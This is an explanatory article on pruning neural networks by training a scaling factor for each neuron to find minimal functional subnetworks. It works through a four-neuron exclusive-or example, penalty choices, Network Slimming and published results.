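# Finding minimal functional subnetworks by learning a scaling factor for each neuron

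## What a minimal functional subnetwork is

A minimal functional subnetwork, or core, is the smallest set of neurons in a trained neural network that still performs a given task when the other neurons contribute nothing. Engineers look for cores because a smaller network takes less computation to run. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for them because a dozen neurons are easier to study than ten thousand. One way to find a core is to multiply each neuron's output by a trainable number, its scaling factor, and let training push most of these factors to zero.

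### A network with four neurons

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons between a network's input and its output are its hidden neurons. In networks for images, a whole channel, which is one filter applied at every position of the picture, counts as one neuron.

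As an example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its task is to compute "exclusive or", so it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has four hidden neurons and hand-picked weights.

| Neuron | Formula | Output on (0,0) | on (0,1) | on (1,0) | on (1,1) | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(0.9x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.9 |
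| C | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | ReLU(1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The output layer multiplies each neuron's output by its outgoing weight, adds the results and subtracts 0.5. For the input (1,0), this gives 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The output is also correct for the other three inputs.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on a set of examples. Here it can be the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, averaged over the four inputs, and it equals zero. Training normally starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it.

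Exclusive or needs only two ReLU neurons, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the right answer for every input. A network with four is overparameterised, meaning it has more neurons and weights than its task requires. Large networks are usually overparameterised too. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times it, and found that the wider ones were no less accurate. Much of the extra width consisted of neurons that could be removed with little change to the network's output. On the ImageNet photo collection, doubling the width multiplied their measure of such neurons by between 3.15 and 3.86, so the dispensable part grew faster than the width.

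To test whether a neuron is dispensable, we can ablate it by replacing its output with a fixed value, then measure the loss. Setting C to zero changes only the output on (1,0), from 1 to 0.9, and raises the loss from 0 to 0.0025. Setting A to zero raises the loss to about 1.36. Pruning permanently removes a neuron along with its incoming and outgoing weights. We can also prune a single weight by setting it to zero, such as the 0.9 between x₁ and A, which removes that connection but keeps the neuron.

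### The core as an optimisation problem

Number the hidden neurons 1 to n. Let mᵢ be 1 if neuron i stays and 0 if it goes, let hᵢ be its ordinary output, and let cᵢ be the value that stands in for that output after removal. Neuron i then passes on

mᵢhᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ

and a core is a solution of this problem:

minimise m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ, subject to L(m) ≤ L(full) + ε

where L(m) is the average loss on a dataset D with the chosen neurons removed, L(full) is the loss of the intact network on the same data, and ε is the tolerance, the rise in loss that the user will accept. In words, the core is the fewest neurons that keep the loss on a stated dataset within a stated tolerance, with the removed neurons held at a stated value.

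All three of those qualifications matter. The four-neuron network is small enough to check every subset by hand, and its core changes whenever one of them does:

| Dataset | Tolerance | Held value | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 0.01 | Zero | A, B, D |
| All four inputs | 0.001 | Zero | A, B, C, D |
| All four inputs | 0.01 | Neuron's average output | A, B |
| All except (1,1) | 0.01 | Zero | A, D |

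Neuron C makes a correction of 0.1 on one input, which matters at the strict tolerance but not at the loose one. D always outputs 1, so replacing it with its average changes nothing, while replacing it with zero shifts every answer by 0.5. B is active only on (1,1), so it is unnecessary if the data doesn't include that input. Calling A and B "the minimal subnetwork for exclusive or" is therefore incomplete without stating the tolerance, the replacement value and the input data.

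The same thing happens in real networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched small image classifiers in two ways. One search tested candidate subnetworks only on sampled images. The other also covered all slight variations of those images, using a verifier, a program that can prove a bound for every input in a region. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the first search kept 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of the resulting subnetworks stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. The second kept 15.8 neurons on average, and all of its subnetworks stayed within the tolerance. Extending the dataset to an infinite set of images therefore added about three neurons. The held value had less effect on size in their experiments. Subnetworks had 20.0 neurons when removed neurons were replaced by zero and 19.2 when they were replaced by their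 average, though subnetworks of the same size may contain different neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a good example of a fully stated search in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which studies small language models trained on Python code. For each of 20 simple completion tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they look for the smallest part of the model that reaches a loss of 0.15 on that task's examples when everything else is frozen at its average value over the original training data. Lower losses are possible but require more connections.

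Keeping the loss low is also a weaker requirement than keeping the behaviour the same. A core could match the full network's error rate while making different mistakes. For this reason, Casper and colleagues count how many of the network's predictions stay unchanged after ablation, and Hadad and colleagues bound the difference between the core's outputs and the full network's. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn from the core how the full network behaves, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a small, accurate classifier.

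Then there is the word "minimal" itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, separate a minimal subnetwork, from which no smaller working part can be taken, from one of minimum size, the smallest that exists anywhere in the network. (A circuit, in this literature, is a set of components that carries out one behaviour of a model.) Hadad and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network of six components. It combines their outputs by exclusive or, written ⊕ below, and the final result always equals x₂:

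- component 1 outputs x₂
- components 2 and 3 both output x₁
- components 4 and 5 both output x₁ ⊕ x₂
- component 6 always outputs 0

Suppose a search has narrowed the network down to components 1, 2 and 3. This set works because the two copies of x₁ cancel, and removing any single component breaks it. A search that tries one removal at a time would stop here and report success, but removing components 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which works alone. Components 2 and 4 also work as a pair, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither works alone, but the pair is twice as large as necessary. Only component 1 is a core in the strict sense defined above.

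### Why exact search fails

A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets of neurons, since each neuron can be kept or removed. Four neurons have 16 subsets, and fifty have about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that measured the loss of a million subsets every second would need nearly 36 years to test them all, and a fifty-first neuron would double the time. Fifty neurons is a tiny network. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 channels, for which the number of subsets has 1,272 digits.

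Testing the smallest subsets first and stopping at the first that works avoids trying them all, but this is only practical if the core is very small. Fifty neurons have about 2.4 million subsets with five members or fewer, but about 47 trillion with exactly twenty.

Researchers are also unlikely to find an efficient exact method. Casper and colleagues note that finding the largest removable set of neurons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a working subnetwork below a given size is NP-hard even for a single input, that restricting the problem to shallow networks does not make it easy, and that even approximating the smallest size is intractable under the standard notions of approximation. These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have some structure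 that makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility but think the experimental evidence is against it.

Exhaustive search does work for toy networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on exclusive or and enumerated its subnetworks, choosing among connections as well as neurons. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly. Not all of these were of the smallest size, but they show that a network may contain many working subnetworks. The definition of a core does not rule out several tying for smallest.

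For anything larger, there are two alternatives to testing every subset. One is a greedy search, which repeatedly measures the effect of ablating each remaining neuron and removes the one whose ablation hurts least. Molchanov and colleagues use this method. For fifty neurons, it needs at most 1,275 measurements instead of a quadrillion, though it can miss cancelling pairs like components 2 and 3 above.

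The other way is to replace the switch mᵢ, which must be 0 or 1, with a scaling factor zᵢ that can take values in between, so that neuron i passes on zᵢhᵢ. A factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes it, and 0.7 reduces its output to 70%. The loss now changes smoothly with the factors, and the same calculation that is used to train weights gives the slope of the loss for every factor at once. Gradient descent can then adjust all fifty factors together, typically over some thousands of steps. However, it follows the slope from where it starts and isn't guaranteed to end at the smallest subset.

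### Counting and summing

Gradient descent creates no pressure to switch neurons off unless the loss penalizes non-zero scaling factors. The two basic measures for this penalty are the L0 count, which is the number of non-zero values in a list, and the L1 sum, which is the sum of their absolute values. For the list (0.9, 0, −0.4, 0.05, 0), the L0 count is 3 and the L1 sum is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.35.

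Now halve every number in the list. The L1 sum drops to 0.675, but the L0 count is still 3. Setting only the 0.05 to zero, on the other hand, lowers the count to 2 and hardly touches the sum. The L0 count is the quantity in the definition of a core, because it registers removals and nothing else. Unfortunately it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The L1 sum does have a slope, but it also charges for the size of the factors worth keeping and shrinks them. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, set out this conflict and get around it with trainable random gates, whose expected count does have a slope. (A gate is a scaling factor restricted to the range from 0 to 1, or to those two values alone.)

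### Compression and understanding

People have wanted small subnetworks for two reasons since at least 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* proposed trimming networks both to improve their performance and to understand them. These aims overlap. *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), lists unimportant neurons as a hazard for interpretation, since a neuron that contributes nothing may have no meaning to find, and suggests compression as a possible remedy. But the aims can call for different choices, especially about the weights.

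For compression, only the final network matters, so the weights can keep training while the factors shrink. In the four-neuron example, training could move the output bias from −0.5 to 0, which would make D unnecessary even with zero as the held value. It could also raise the 0.9 in A to 1 and change B's outgoing weight to −2, which would make C unnecessary. The remaining two-neuron network would compute exclusive or perfectly. In *Model Carving*, Zheng and Sharma (2026) train the gates and weights of language models together, with one gate for each attention or feed-forward block (the two kinds of block that alternate in such models). The trimmed models need up to 34% less computation per token than the full-depth models they start from.

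Retraining the weights is a problem when the goal is to understand the original network. The two neurons left afterward do work that C and D used to share, so they are poor evidence of how the original four divided it up. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), a software toolkit for finding subnetworks in trained models, therefore freezes the weights and trains only the mask that determines what stays.

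The measure of size can differ too. Zheng and Sharma count the computation each block uses. Molchanov and colleagues remove whole channels because ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zero weights. Gao and colleagues report the number of connections because a person has to trace them to interpret the result.

The steps come in the same order whatever the aim. Researchers first attach a scaling factor to every neuron, usually starting at 1, and decide whether to train the weights alongside the factors. They then train the factors on the chosen dataset, adding a penalty to the loss so that a factor stays away from zero only if its neuron lowers the original loss enough to outweigh the penalty. When training ends, many factors will be close to zero but not exactly zero, so they set a threshold and remove every neuron whose factor is below it. Finally, they run the remaining network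 on data not used in the search, with the removed neurons held at their stated value, and check that the loss is still within the tolerance.

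## Attaching the scaling factors and deciding what else to train

Take a layer of n hidden neurons with outputs h₁ to hₙ. A neuron in the next layer ordinarily computes the sum

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + b

where vᵢ is the outgoing weight of neuron i and b is a bias. Once every neuron has a scaling factor, written sᵢ from here on, the sum becomes

v₁s₁h₁ + v₂s₂h₂ + … + vₙsₙhₙ + b

The same sᵢ appears in the sum of every neuron that neuron i feeds, so one number scales its whole contribution.

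In the exclusive-or network of the previous section, the outputs are correct when every factor is 1, so the gradient of the loss is zero and only the penalty changes the factors at first. Lowering A's factor from 1 to 0.9 raises the loss from 0 to about 0.0136, while lowering C's by the same amount raises it to 0.000025. A penalty that applies equally to both factors will therefore lower C's much further before the loss gradient offsets the penalty.

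### Where the factor sits

For a ReLU neuron, it doesn't matter whether the scaling factor comes before or after the activation function, because ReLU(su) = s·ReLU(u) for any s ≥ 0. For other functions, the position does matter. Kruschke and Movellan's *Benefits of Gain* (1991) multiplied each neuron's weighted sum by a trainable number, called the gain, before applying the logistic function. That function maps 0 to 0.5, so a neuron with zero gain outputs 0.5 for every input. The neuron then carries no information, and the next layer's biases can absorb its constant contribution.

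Their experiment is an early version of the whole procedure. The network had to reproduce which one of eight inputs was on, using 16 hidden neurons where three are enough (2³ = 8). Training the gains with no penalty left all 16 neurons active. A penalty on the squared gains lowered the average gain to 0.34 or 0.23, depending on its strength, but reduced none to zero, so a poorly chosen penalty may only shrink the gains. A penalty on pairs of neurons that had large gains and correlated weighted sums did remove neurons. At its strongest setting, it left 3.2 neurons on average, and exactly three in 12 of 15 runs, though training took almost three times as long.

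Most modern image networks already contain a suitable factor, as part of batch normalisation. During training a network processes its examples in small batches. For each channel, batch normalisation takes the incoming value z, subtracts the batch mean m, divides by the batch's standard deviation σ, and then rescales and shifts the result:

ẑ = (z − m) / √(σ² + ε), output = γẑ + β

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and each channel has its own trainable γ and β. After training, stored averages replace the batch statistics. *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses γ as the scaling factor, which adds no parameters to the network.

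However, γ multiplies only part of the output. With γ at zero, a channel followed by a ReLU still outputs ReLU(β) for every image, and this constant is the held value cᵢ in the definition of a core. Deleting the channel would change the held value to zero. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) therefore move the constant's effect into the next layer's bias, or into its stored mean if that layer has batch normalisation, and only then delete the channel. The correction is exact unless the next layer pads the edges of its input with zeros.

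A strongly negative β causes a different error, because the channel then outputs zero on nearly every image even if its γ is large. The survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He and Xiao, 2023) describes one method that evaluates channels by γ and β together for this reason.

The alternative is to add a separate factor after batch normalisation, as Huang and Wang (2017) do in *Data-Driven Sparse Structure Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, so that a factor of zero removes β as well. A separate factor also works in networks without batch normalisation and where engineers keep γ and β fixed, as they often do when adapting a trained network to a task that only allows small batches. Putting the factor before batch normalisation is useless because the division by σ cancels it.

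| Position of the factor | The neuron passes on | With the factor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| After a ReLU | s·ReLU(u) | 0 |
| Before a logistic function | logistic(su) | 0.5 for every input |
| γ in batch normalisation | ReLU(γẑ + β) | ReLU(β) for every input |
| Separate, after batch normalisation | ReLU(s(γẑ + β)) | 0 |
| Separate, before batch normalisation | The same output for any s above 0 | ReLU(β) for every input |

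The factor can also scale a unit larger than a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, an attention block contains several heads. Each head collects information from other positions in the text, and an output matrix combines the results. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) scales each head's result just before that matrix. Huang and Wang use a factor s for each residual block, which normally adds a computed correction F(r) to its input r. The factor scales the correction, so the block outputs r + sF(r) and passes its input through unchanged when s = 0. Larger units need fewer factors, but the search can't separate the useful neurons in a block from the useless ones.

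### Frozen weights or joint training

Freezing the weights suits work that aims to understand a network, because retraining would change what each neuron computes. Even with frozen weights, a surviving neuron's inputs may shift as the scaling factors in earlier layers shrink. Nam and colleagues froze the weights of Llama 3 language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and fitted one gate per attention head, which took minutes. They then tested the gates by switching off heads. Switching off those the gates marked as helpful made the correct text less probable, while switching off those marked as irrelevant changed almost nothing.

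Freezing the weights doesn't fully preserve the original network if the factors can take any value. Removing C from the exclusive-or network gives a loss of 0.0025. Raising the factors of A and B to 1.05 then lowers the loss to about 0.0014, by spreading C's missing correction over two inputs. Although the weights are frozen, the two outgoing weights are in effect 5% larger, so the result is a lightly retrained network. Someone who wants to describe the original should restrict the factors to gates between 0 and 1, and set the surviving ones back to 1 before measuring the loss.

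The extra freedom is useful for compression. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze the weights and let the factors on attention heads and feed-forward neurons take any value from zero upwards. After training, they delete the components whose factors are zero and multiply the remaining factors into the weights. They freeze the weights to reduce the training required. A model with 685 billion parameters needs only tens of millions of factors, and the search converges after fewer than 30 million tokens (word fragments) of text, whereas earlier methods that also trained the weights often needed large amounts of data resembling the original training text. In the best cases, removing 20% of the components reduced performance on downstream tasks by about 1%.

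Freezing the weights also means that setting every factor to 1 recovers the original model, so it can supply target predictions without a second copy in memory. Huang and colleagues add a loss term that penalises differences between these predictions and those of the pruned model. This brings the search closer to preserving the model's behaviour as well as its accuracy.

Joint training also suits compression when the budget allows it, but its results are easy to misread. Liu and colleagues train a baseline network without a penalty and a second network with one, then prune the second. The remaining core comes from a network trained to use few channels, so we may learn little from it about how the baseline works.

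Gated Batch Normalization, an intermediate scheme described by He and Xiao, alternates between two phases. The first trains only the gates and the final layer, for a single pass over a small amount of data. The second fine-tunes the whole sparse network. The first phase gives scores for a nearly frozen network, but after the first round that network is no longer the original.

### The rescaling problem

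Joint training also undermines the penalty. Only the product of a neuron's scaling factor s and an outgoing weight v affects the next layer. If a neuron has s = 1 and v = 2, dividing s by 10 and multiplying v by 10 keeps the product at 2 and leaves every output of the network unchanged. But an L1 penalty λ|s|, where λ sets its strength, drops to a tenth. Repeating this can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero while the neuron keeps working, so in principle an L1 penalty on the factors alone needn't remove any neurons.

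Ye and colleagues' argument concerns a deep network without activation functions. If the penalty covers only the weights of every second layer, dividing those weights by a number above 1 and multiplying the weights of the other layers by the same number lowers the penalty without changing the output or bringing any weight to zero.

Thresholding can remove the wrong neuron for the same reason. Suppose one neuron has s = 0.05 and v = 20, and another has s = 0.5 and v = 0.2. If their outputs h are of similar size, the first contributes ten times as much as the second, but a threshold of 0.1 on s removes the first and keeps the second.

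How far a real network drifts in this direction depends on the training run. Gradient descent explores such trades very inefficiently, as Ye and colleagues point out, so the factors may shrink quickly or wander for a long time. Their final values then depend partly on the learning rate and when training stopped.

Freezing the weights removes this problem because v can't grow. The factor s is then the fraction of its original contribution that a neuron keeps. Rescaling the trained network beforehand, for example by making h ten times larger and v ten times smaller, wouldn't change the search, because the product svh would be the same for every s.

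### What weight decay changes

Most training runs include weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. This gives v a price, so the trade between s and v has to stop somewhere. To find out where, suppose that the task fixes the product at sv = c, and take s and v to be positive. The cost is λs + μv², where μ is the strength of the weight decay. Substituting v = c/s turns it into

λs + μc²/s²

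The slope of this expression is λ − 2μc²/s³, which equals zero at

s = (2μc²/λ)^(1/3)

At this point the second term is exactly half the first, so the total is 1.5λs. Writing it in terms of c, and allowing for negative values, gives

lowest cost = 1.5 · λ^(2/3) · (2μ)^(1/3) · |c|^(2/3)

The price of a contribution is therefore proportional to |c|^(2/3), although the penalty on the factor was an ordinary L1 penalty.

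The 2/3 power favours sparsity more than L1 does. Let λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, so the penalty is 1.5|c|^(2/3), and suppose two identical neurons can share a total contribution of 1 in any proportion. The total penalty is 1.5 if one neuron contributes everything and about 1.89 if each contributes half. An L1 penalty on the contributions would be 1 in both cases, so it would favour neither split. The new penalty also gets steeper as c approaches zero, so small contributions are removed first, while large ones shrink relatively little.

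The drawback is that a neuron can't recover once s and v are both zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to s is proportional to v, and the gradient with respect to v is proportional to s, so neither changes again, even if the neuron would have been useful later in training. Which of two otherwise identical neurons remains may depend only on their starting values.

In *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) prove a general version. They write each group of weights as a product of D factors, apply ordinary weight decay to every factor, and show that the local minima are the same as under a penalty with the power 2/D. Two factors give the power 1, which is L1, and three give 2/3. The derivation above is equivalent to the three-factor case, because λ|s| is the minimum of λ(a² + b²)/2 subject to ab = s.

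Kolb and colleagues also calculate how fast the factors reach the balance that this result assumes. In idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the imbalance shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the strength of the decay. With weak decay, a short training run may end well before the 2/3 power describes the actual penalty on the neurons.

### What batch normalisation fixes

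Incoming weights can compensate for a smaller s, just as outgoing weights can. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so s can shrink. If weight decay covers both sets of weights, the same kind of calculation gives a penalty proportional to |c|^(1/2).

Batch normalisation prevents the incoming weights from making up for a smaller γ. When these weights grow tenfold, so do z, its mean and its standard deviation, and ẑ stays the same apart from the effect of ε. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for using γ, and argue that in a network without batch normalisation the size of a scaling factor is not a meaningful measure of a channel's importance. Kruschke and Movellan had proposed getting a similar effect by holding the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector at 1, so that only the gain set the scale.

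A channel's outgoing weights can still compensate for a smaller γ. Dividing the channel's γ and β by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. If the next layer also has batch normalisation and nothing bypasses it, all the γ and β values in a layer can shrink tenfold together without any change to the outgoing weights, because the next normalisation restores the scale.

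This complicates comparisons of factors across layers. Ye and colleagues defend such comparisons by noting that every γ multiplies a normalised quantity, but the effect of the product still depends on the outgoing weights and on the next normalisation. The relative sizes of the γ values are more informative within one layer, provided that the outgoing weights are of similar size.

When a separate scaling factor s follows batch normalisation, as in Huang and Wang's method, s can also shrink while γ and β grow to offset it. Freezing or penalising γ and β limits this.

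### Network Slimming

Network Slimming, the method of Liu and colleagues, became a common reference point, and He and Xiao describe several later methods by how they depart from it. It has four steps:

1. Start every γ at 0.5, which gave more accurate baselines than starting at 1.
2. Train the weights and the γ values together, with an L1 penalty on γ.
3. Rank all γ values in the network, remove the channels in the lowest chosen percentage, and copy the remaining weights into a narrower network.
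4. Fine-tune the narrower network, and repeat the procedure if a smaller one is needed.

Liu and colleagues applied it to three types of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the table are collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

| Network and data | Channels removed | Parameters removed | Baseline error | Error after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
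| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 88.5% | 6.34% | 6.20% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 65.2% | 6.11% | 5.65% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 35.2% | 5.42% | 5.27% |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 75.1% | 26.74% | 26.52% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 60% | 29.7% | 23.37% | 23.91% |
| VGG-A, ImageNet | 50% | 82.5% | 36.69% | 36.66% |

The changes in error are mostly small, even though these networks kept half or fewer of their channels. The first row's improvement is 14 of 10,000 test images, so it is safer to say that accuracy held steady than that pruning improved it.

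On ImageNet, the method removed 5,094 of the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers, but only 378 of the 2,752 convolutional channels. Since most of the computation happens in the convolutional layers, total computation fell by only 30%.

Repeating the procedure on VGGNet with CIFAR-10 gave a network with 1,034 of the original 5,504 channels and an error of 5.96%. To avoid losing a whole layer, Liu and colleagues removed at most half of each layer's channels per round. Seven of the later layers lost half their channels in each of four rounds, going from 512 to 32. The limit determined their final width, so 32 isn't evidence of how many channels the task needs. Two more rounds of pruning raised the error to 9.70%, even after fine-tuning.

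### Pretrained networks and whole blocks

Ye and colleagues wanted to prune networks that others had trained without any penalty on γ. The γ values in these networks can be so large that shrinking them takes as long as training from scratch. To avoid this, they exploit the rescaling problem by multiplying γ by a small number such as 0.01 and the next layer's weights by its inverse before pruning, then reversing the change afterwards. Their update rule subtracts a fixed amount from the size of γ at each step and stops at exactly zero, so a γ that starts a hundred times smaller needs about a hundredth of the steps if the loss doesn't counteract the shrinking. They suggest starting γ at roughly a hundred times the amount subtracted per step.

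This method cut ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, from 44.7 million parameters to 17.3 million and raised its error from 23.6% to 25.4%. Pruning took 5 to 10 passes over the data, compared with more than a hundred for ordinary training. The trick also shows that the absolute size of γ is partly a matter of convention, so a threshold such as 0.01 means little unless the scale of the weights is also given.

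A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gives some reason to prune a large network instead of training a small one directly. A pruned network with 207,583 parameters reached 87.6% accuracy, while one with 224,008 parameters that Ye and colleagues trained from scratch reached 86.3%. In another experiment, pruning removed 86% of the parameters from a network that separates objects from their background. The network improved on four of five test sets, but its score on the hardest one fell from 83.2% to 79.1%, a loss that an average over all five would have hidden.

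Huang and Wang treat both earlier methods as special cases of their own method, in which a factor can belong to a channel, a group of channels or a residual block. They train everything from scratch in one run and don't fine-tune afterwards. Removing whole blocks from ResNet-50 left a 41-layer network with 15% less computation and raised the ImageNet error from 23.9% to 24.6%. A 32-layer version used 31% less computation and had an error of 25.8%.

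It's unclear from Huang and Wang's results which layers are dispensable. In ResNets trained on CIFAR, pruning removed the early blocks first. In ResNeXt-50, a related network trained on ImageNet, one of the pruned versions lost all three blocks of the final stage. Huang and Wang found this hard to reconcile with the usual practice of giving late stages more capacity.

Huang and Wang also found that applying the same penalty to every factor can be a poor choice. Pruning all the convolutional layers of VGG-16 gave disappointing results. The last group of these layers accounts for only 9% of the network's computation, so removing channels there saves little computation. They set the penalty for that group to zero and pruned only the earlier layers, which cut the computation by about 75% but raised the error from 27.5% to 31.5%.

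## Choosing the penalty that drives factors to zero

Take a trained network with frozen weights, and let only one neuron's scaling factor s change. If the loss is lowest at s = 1, it rises on either side roughly as a parabola, (a/2)(s − 1)². The number a measures how much the network depends on the neuron, since setting s to zero raises the loss by a/2. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, training minimises

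(a/2)(s − 1)² + λ|s|

For positive s, the slope of this expression is a(s − 1) + λ, which equals zero at s = 1 − λ/a. If λ is larger than a, the slope is positive for every s above zero, so the lowest point is zero itself. The two cases combine into

s = max(0, 1 − λ/a)

With λ = 0.1, a neuron with a = 2 ends with a factor of 0.95, one with a = 0.5 ends with 0.8, and one with a = 0.05 ends with 0. This rule, called soft thresholding, removes every neuron for which a is at most λ and shrinks the factors of the rest, with the least important neurons' factors shrinking most. Raising λ removes more neurons and shrinks the remaining factors further.

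The exclusive-or network shows why the shrinkage matters. Its values of a are 2.71 for neuron A, 1.805 for B, 0.005 for C and 0.5 for D. Training all four factors together with λ = 0.1 gives 0.91 for A, 0.81 for B, 0 for C and 0.84 for D. These differ from the one-neuron formula's values because shrinking one neuron's factor changes the errors used to train the others. A, B and D are the correct core for a tolerance of 0.01, but their shrunken factors give a loss of 0.028, which is too high. Setting the three factors back to 1 lowers the loss to 0.0025. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.01 also helps, since it keeps the same three neurons with factors between 0.99 and 1.03.

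### Reaching exactly zero

The formula gives exact zeros, but ordinary training doesn't reach them. The slope of the L1 penalty jumps from −λ to λ at zero, and subgradient descent, the usual method, applies whichever slope holds on the factor's current side of zero.

For the neuron with a = 0.05, when λ = 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the total slope is about 0.05 if s is slightly positive, so each step lowers s by 0.005. If s is slightly negative, the slope is about −0.15, so a step raises s by 0.015. Starting from 0.003, s goes to −0.002, 0.013, 0.008 and back to 0.003, then repeats the cycle. A smaller learning rate narrows the cycle but does not end it.

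A proximal step handles the loss and the penalty separately. It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which moves the factor s from 0.003 to 0.008. It then moves s towards zero by the learning rate times λ, here 0.01, stopping at zero if the move would cross it, so s becomes exactly zero. The factor stays at zero as long as the slope of the loss is smaller than λ, and it can become nonzero again if the neuron becomes useful later.

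Bui, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming*, apply this idea to the batch-normalisation factors γ. They keep a second copy of each factor, ξ, so that γ can serve accuracy while ξ serves sparsity, and a quadratic term of strength κ pulls the two together. The weights follow ordinary gradient descent, and the factors follow

γ ← (αγ + κξ)/(α + κ) − g/(α + κ)

ξ ← S((αξ + κγ)/(α + κ), λ/(α + κ))

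Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to γ, α is the inverse of the learning rate, and S(x, t) moves x towards zero by t, stopping if it reaches zero.

On average, 4,105 of VGG-19's 5,504 factors ended at exactly zero on CIFAR-10, and 3,057 did on CIFAR-100. Across the networks tested, accuracy was at most 1.56 percentage points below that of networks trained without the penalty, and removing the zero channels didn't change accuracy. The original Network Slimming still gave more accurate networks on CIFAR-100 after both versions were fine-tuned, so the proximal method's main advantage is avoiding retraining and the choice of a threshold.

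Bui and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough. ReLU networks break the smoothness condition, although training still settled in the team's experiments. Even when the proof applies, it only guarantees convergence to a critical point, where the slope is zero, and a network can have many critical points with different numbers of surviving neurons.

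### Penalties that flatten out

Exact zeros don't cure the shrinkage, because the L1 penalty has the same slope at s = 0.9 as at s = 0.01. A penalty that is steep near zero and flatter further out would remove weak neurons and disturb strong ones less. Two common choices are the lp penalty, |s|^p with p between 0 and 1, and the transformed L1 penalty,

(k + 1)|s| / (k + |s|)

which approaches the L0 count as k goes to zero and L1 as k grows. The next table gives the best value of s for the three example neurons, with λ = 0.1.

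| Penalty | Cost for s ≥ 0 | a = 2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | λs² | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| L1 | λs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| lp, p = 1/2 | λ√s | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Transformed L1, k = 1 | 2λs/(1 + s) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0 |
| L0 | λ if s is not zero | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lp penalty creates a new problem because its slope becomes infinite at zero. For the neuron with a = 0.5, keeping the factor at 0.89 gives a much lower total of loss and penalty than removing the neuron. However, if the factor ever falls below about 0.01, the penalty outweighs the loss and pushes it to zero. Which neurons remain can therefore depend on where the factors start and on noise during training.

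Bui, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Network Slimming with Nonconvex Regularization*, compared these penalties on VGG-19. They trained each version five times on CIFAR-10, removed the 70% of channels with the smallest factors, and measured accuracy before and after retraining.

| Penalty | All channels | 70% removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 93.63% | 28.28% | 93.91% |
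| lp, p = 3/4 | 93.53% | 88.87% | 93.90% |
| lp, p = 1/2 | 93.57% | 40.07% | 93.77% |
| lp, p = 1/4 | 86.97% | 47.59% | 92.15% |
| Transformed L1, k = 10 | 93.64% | 47.70% | 93.86% |
| Transformed L1, k = 1 | 93.55% | 93.54% | 93.86% |
| Transformed L1, k = 0.5 | 93.15% | 93.14% | 93.75% |

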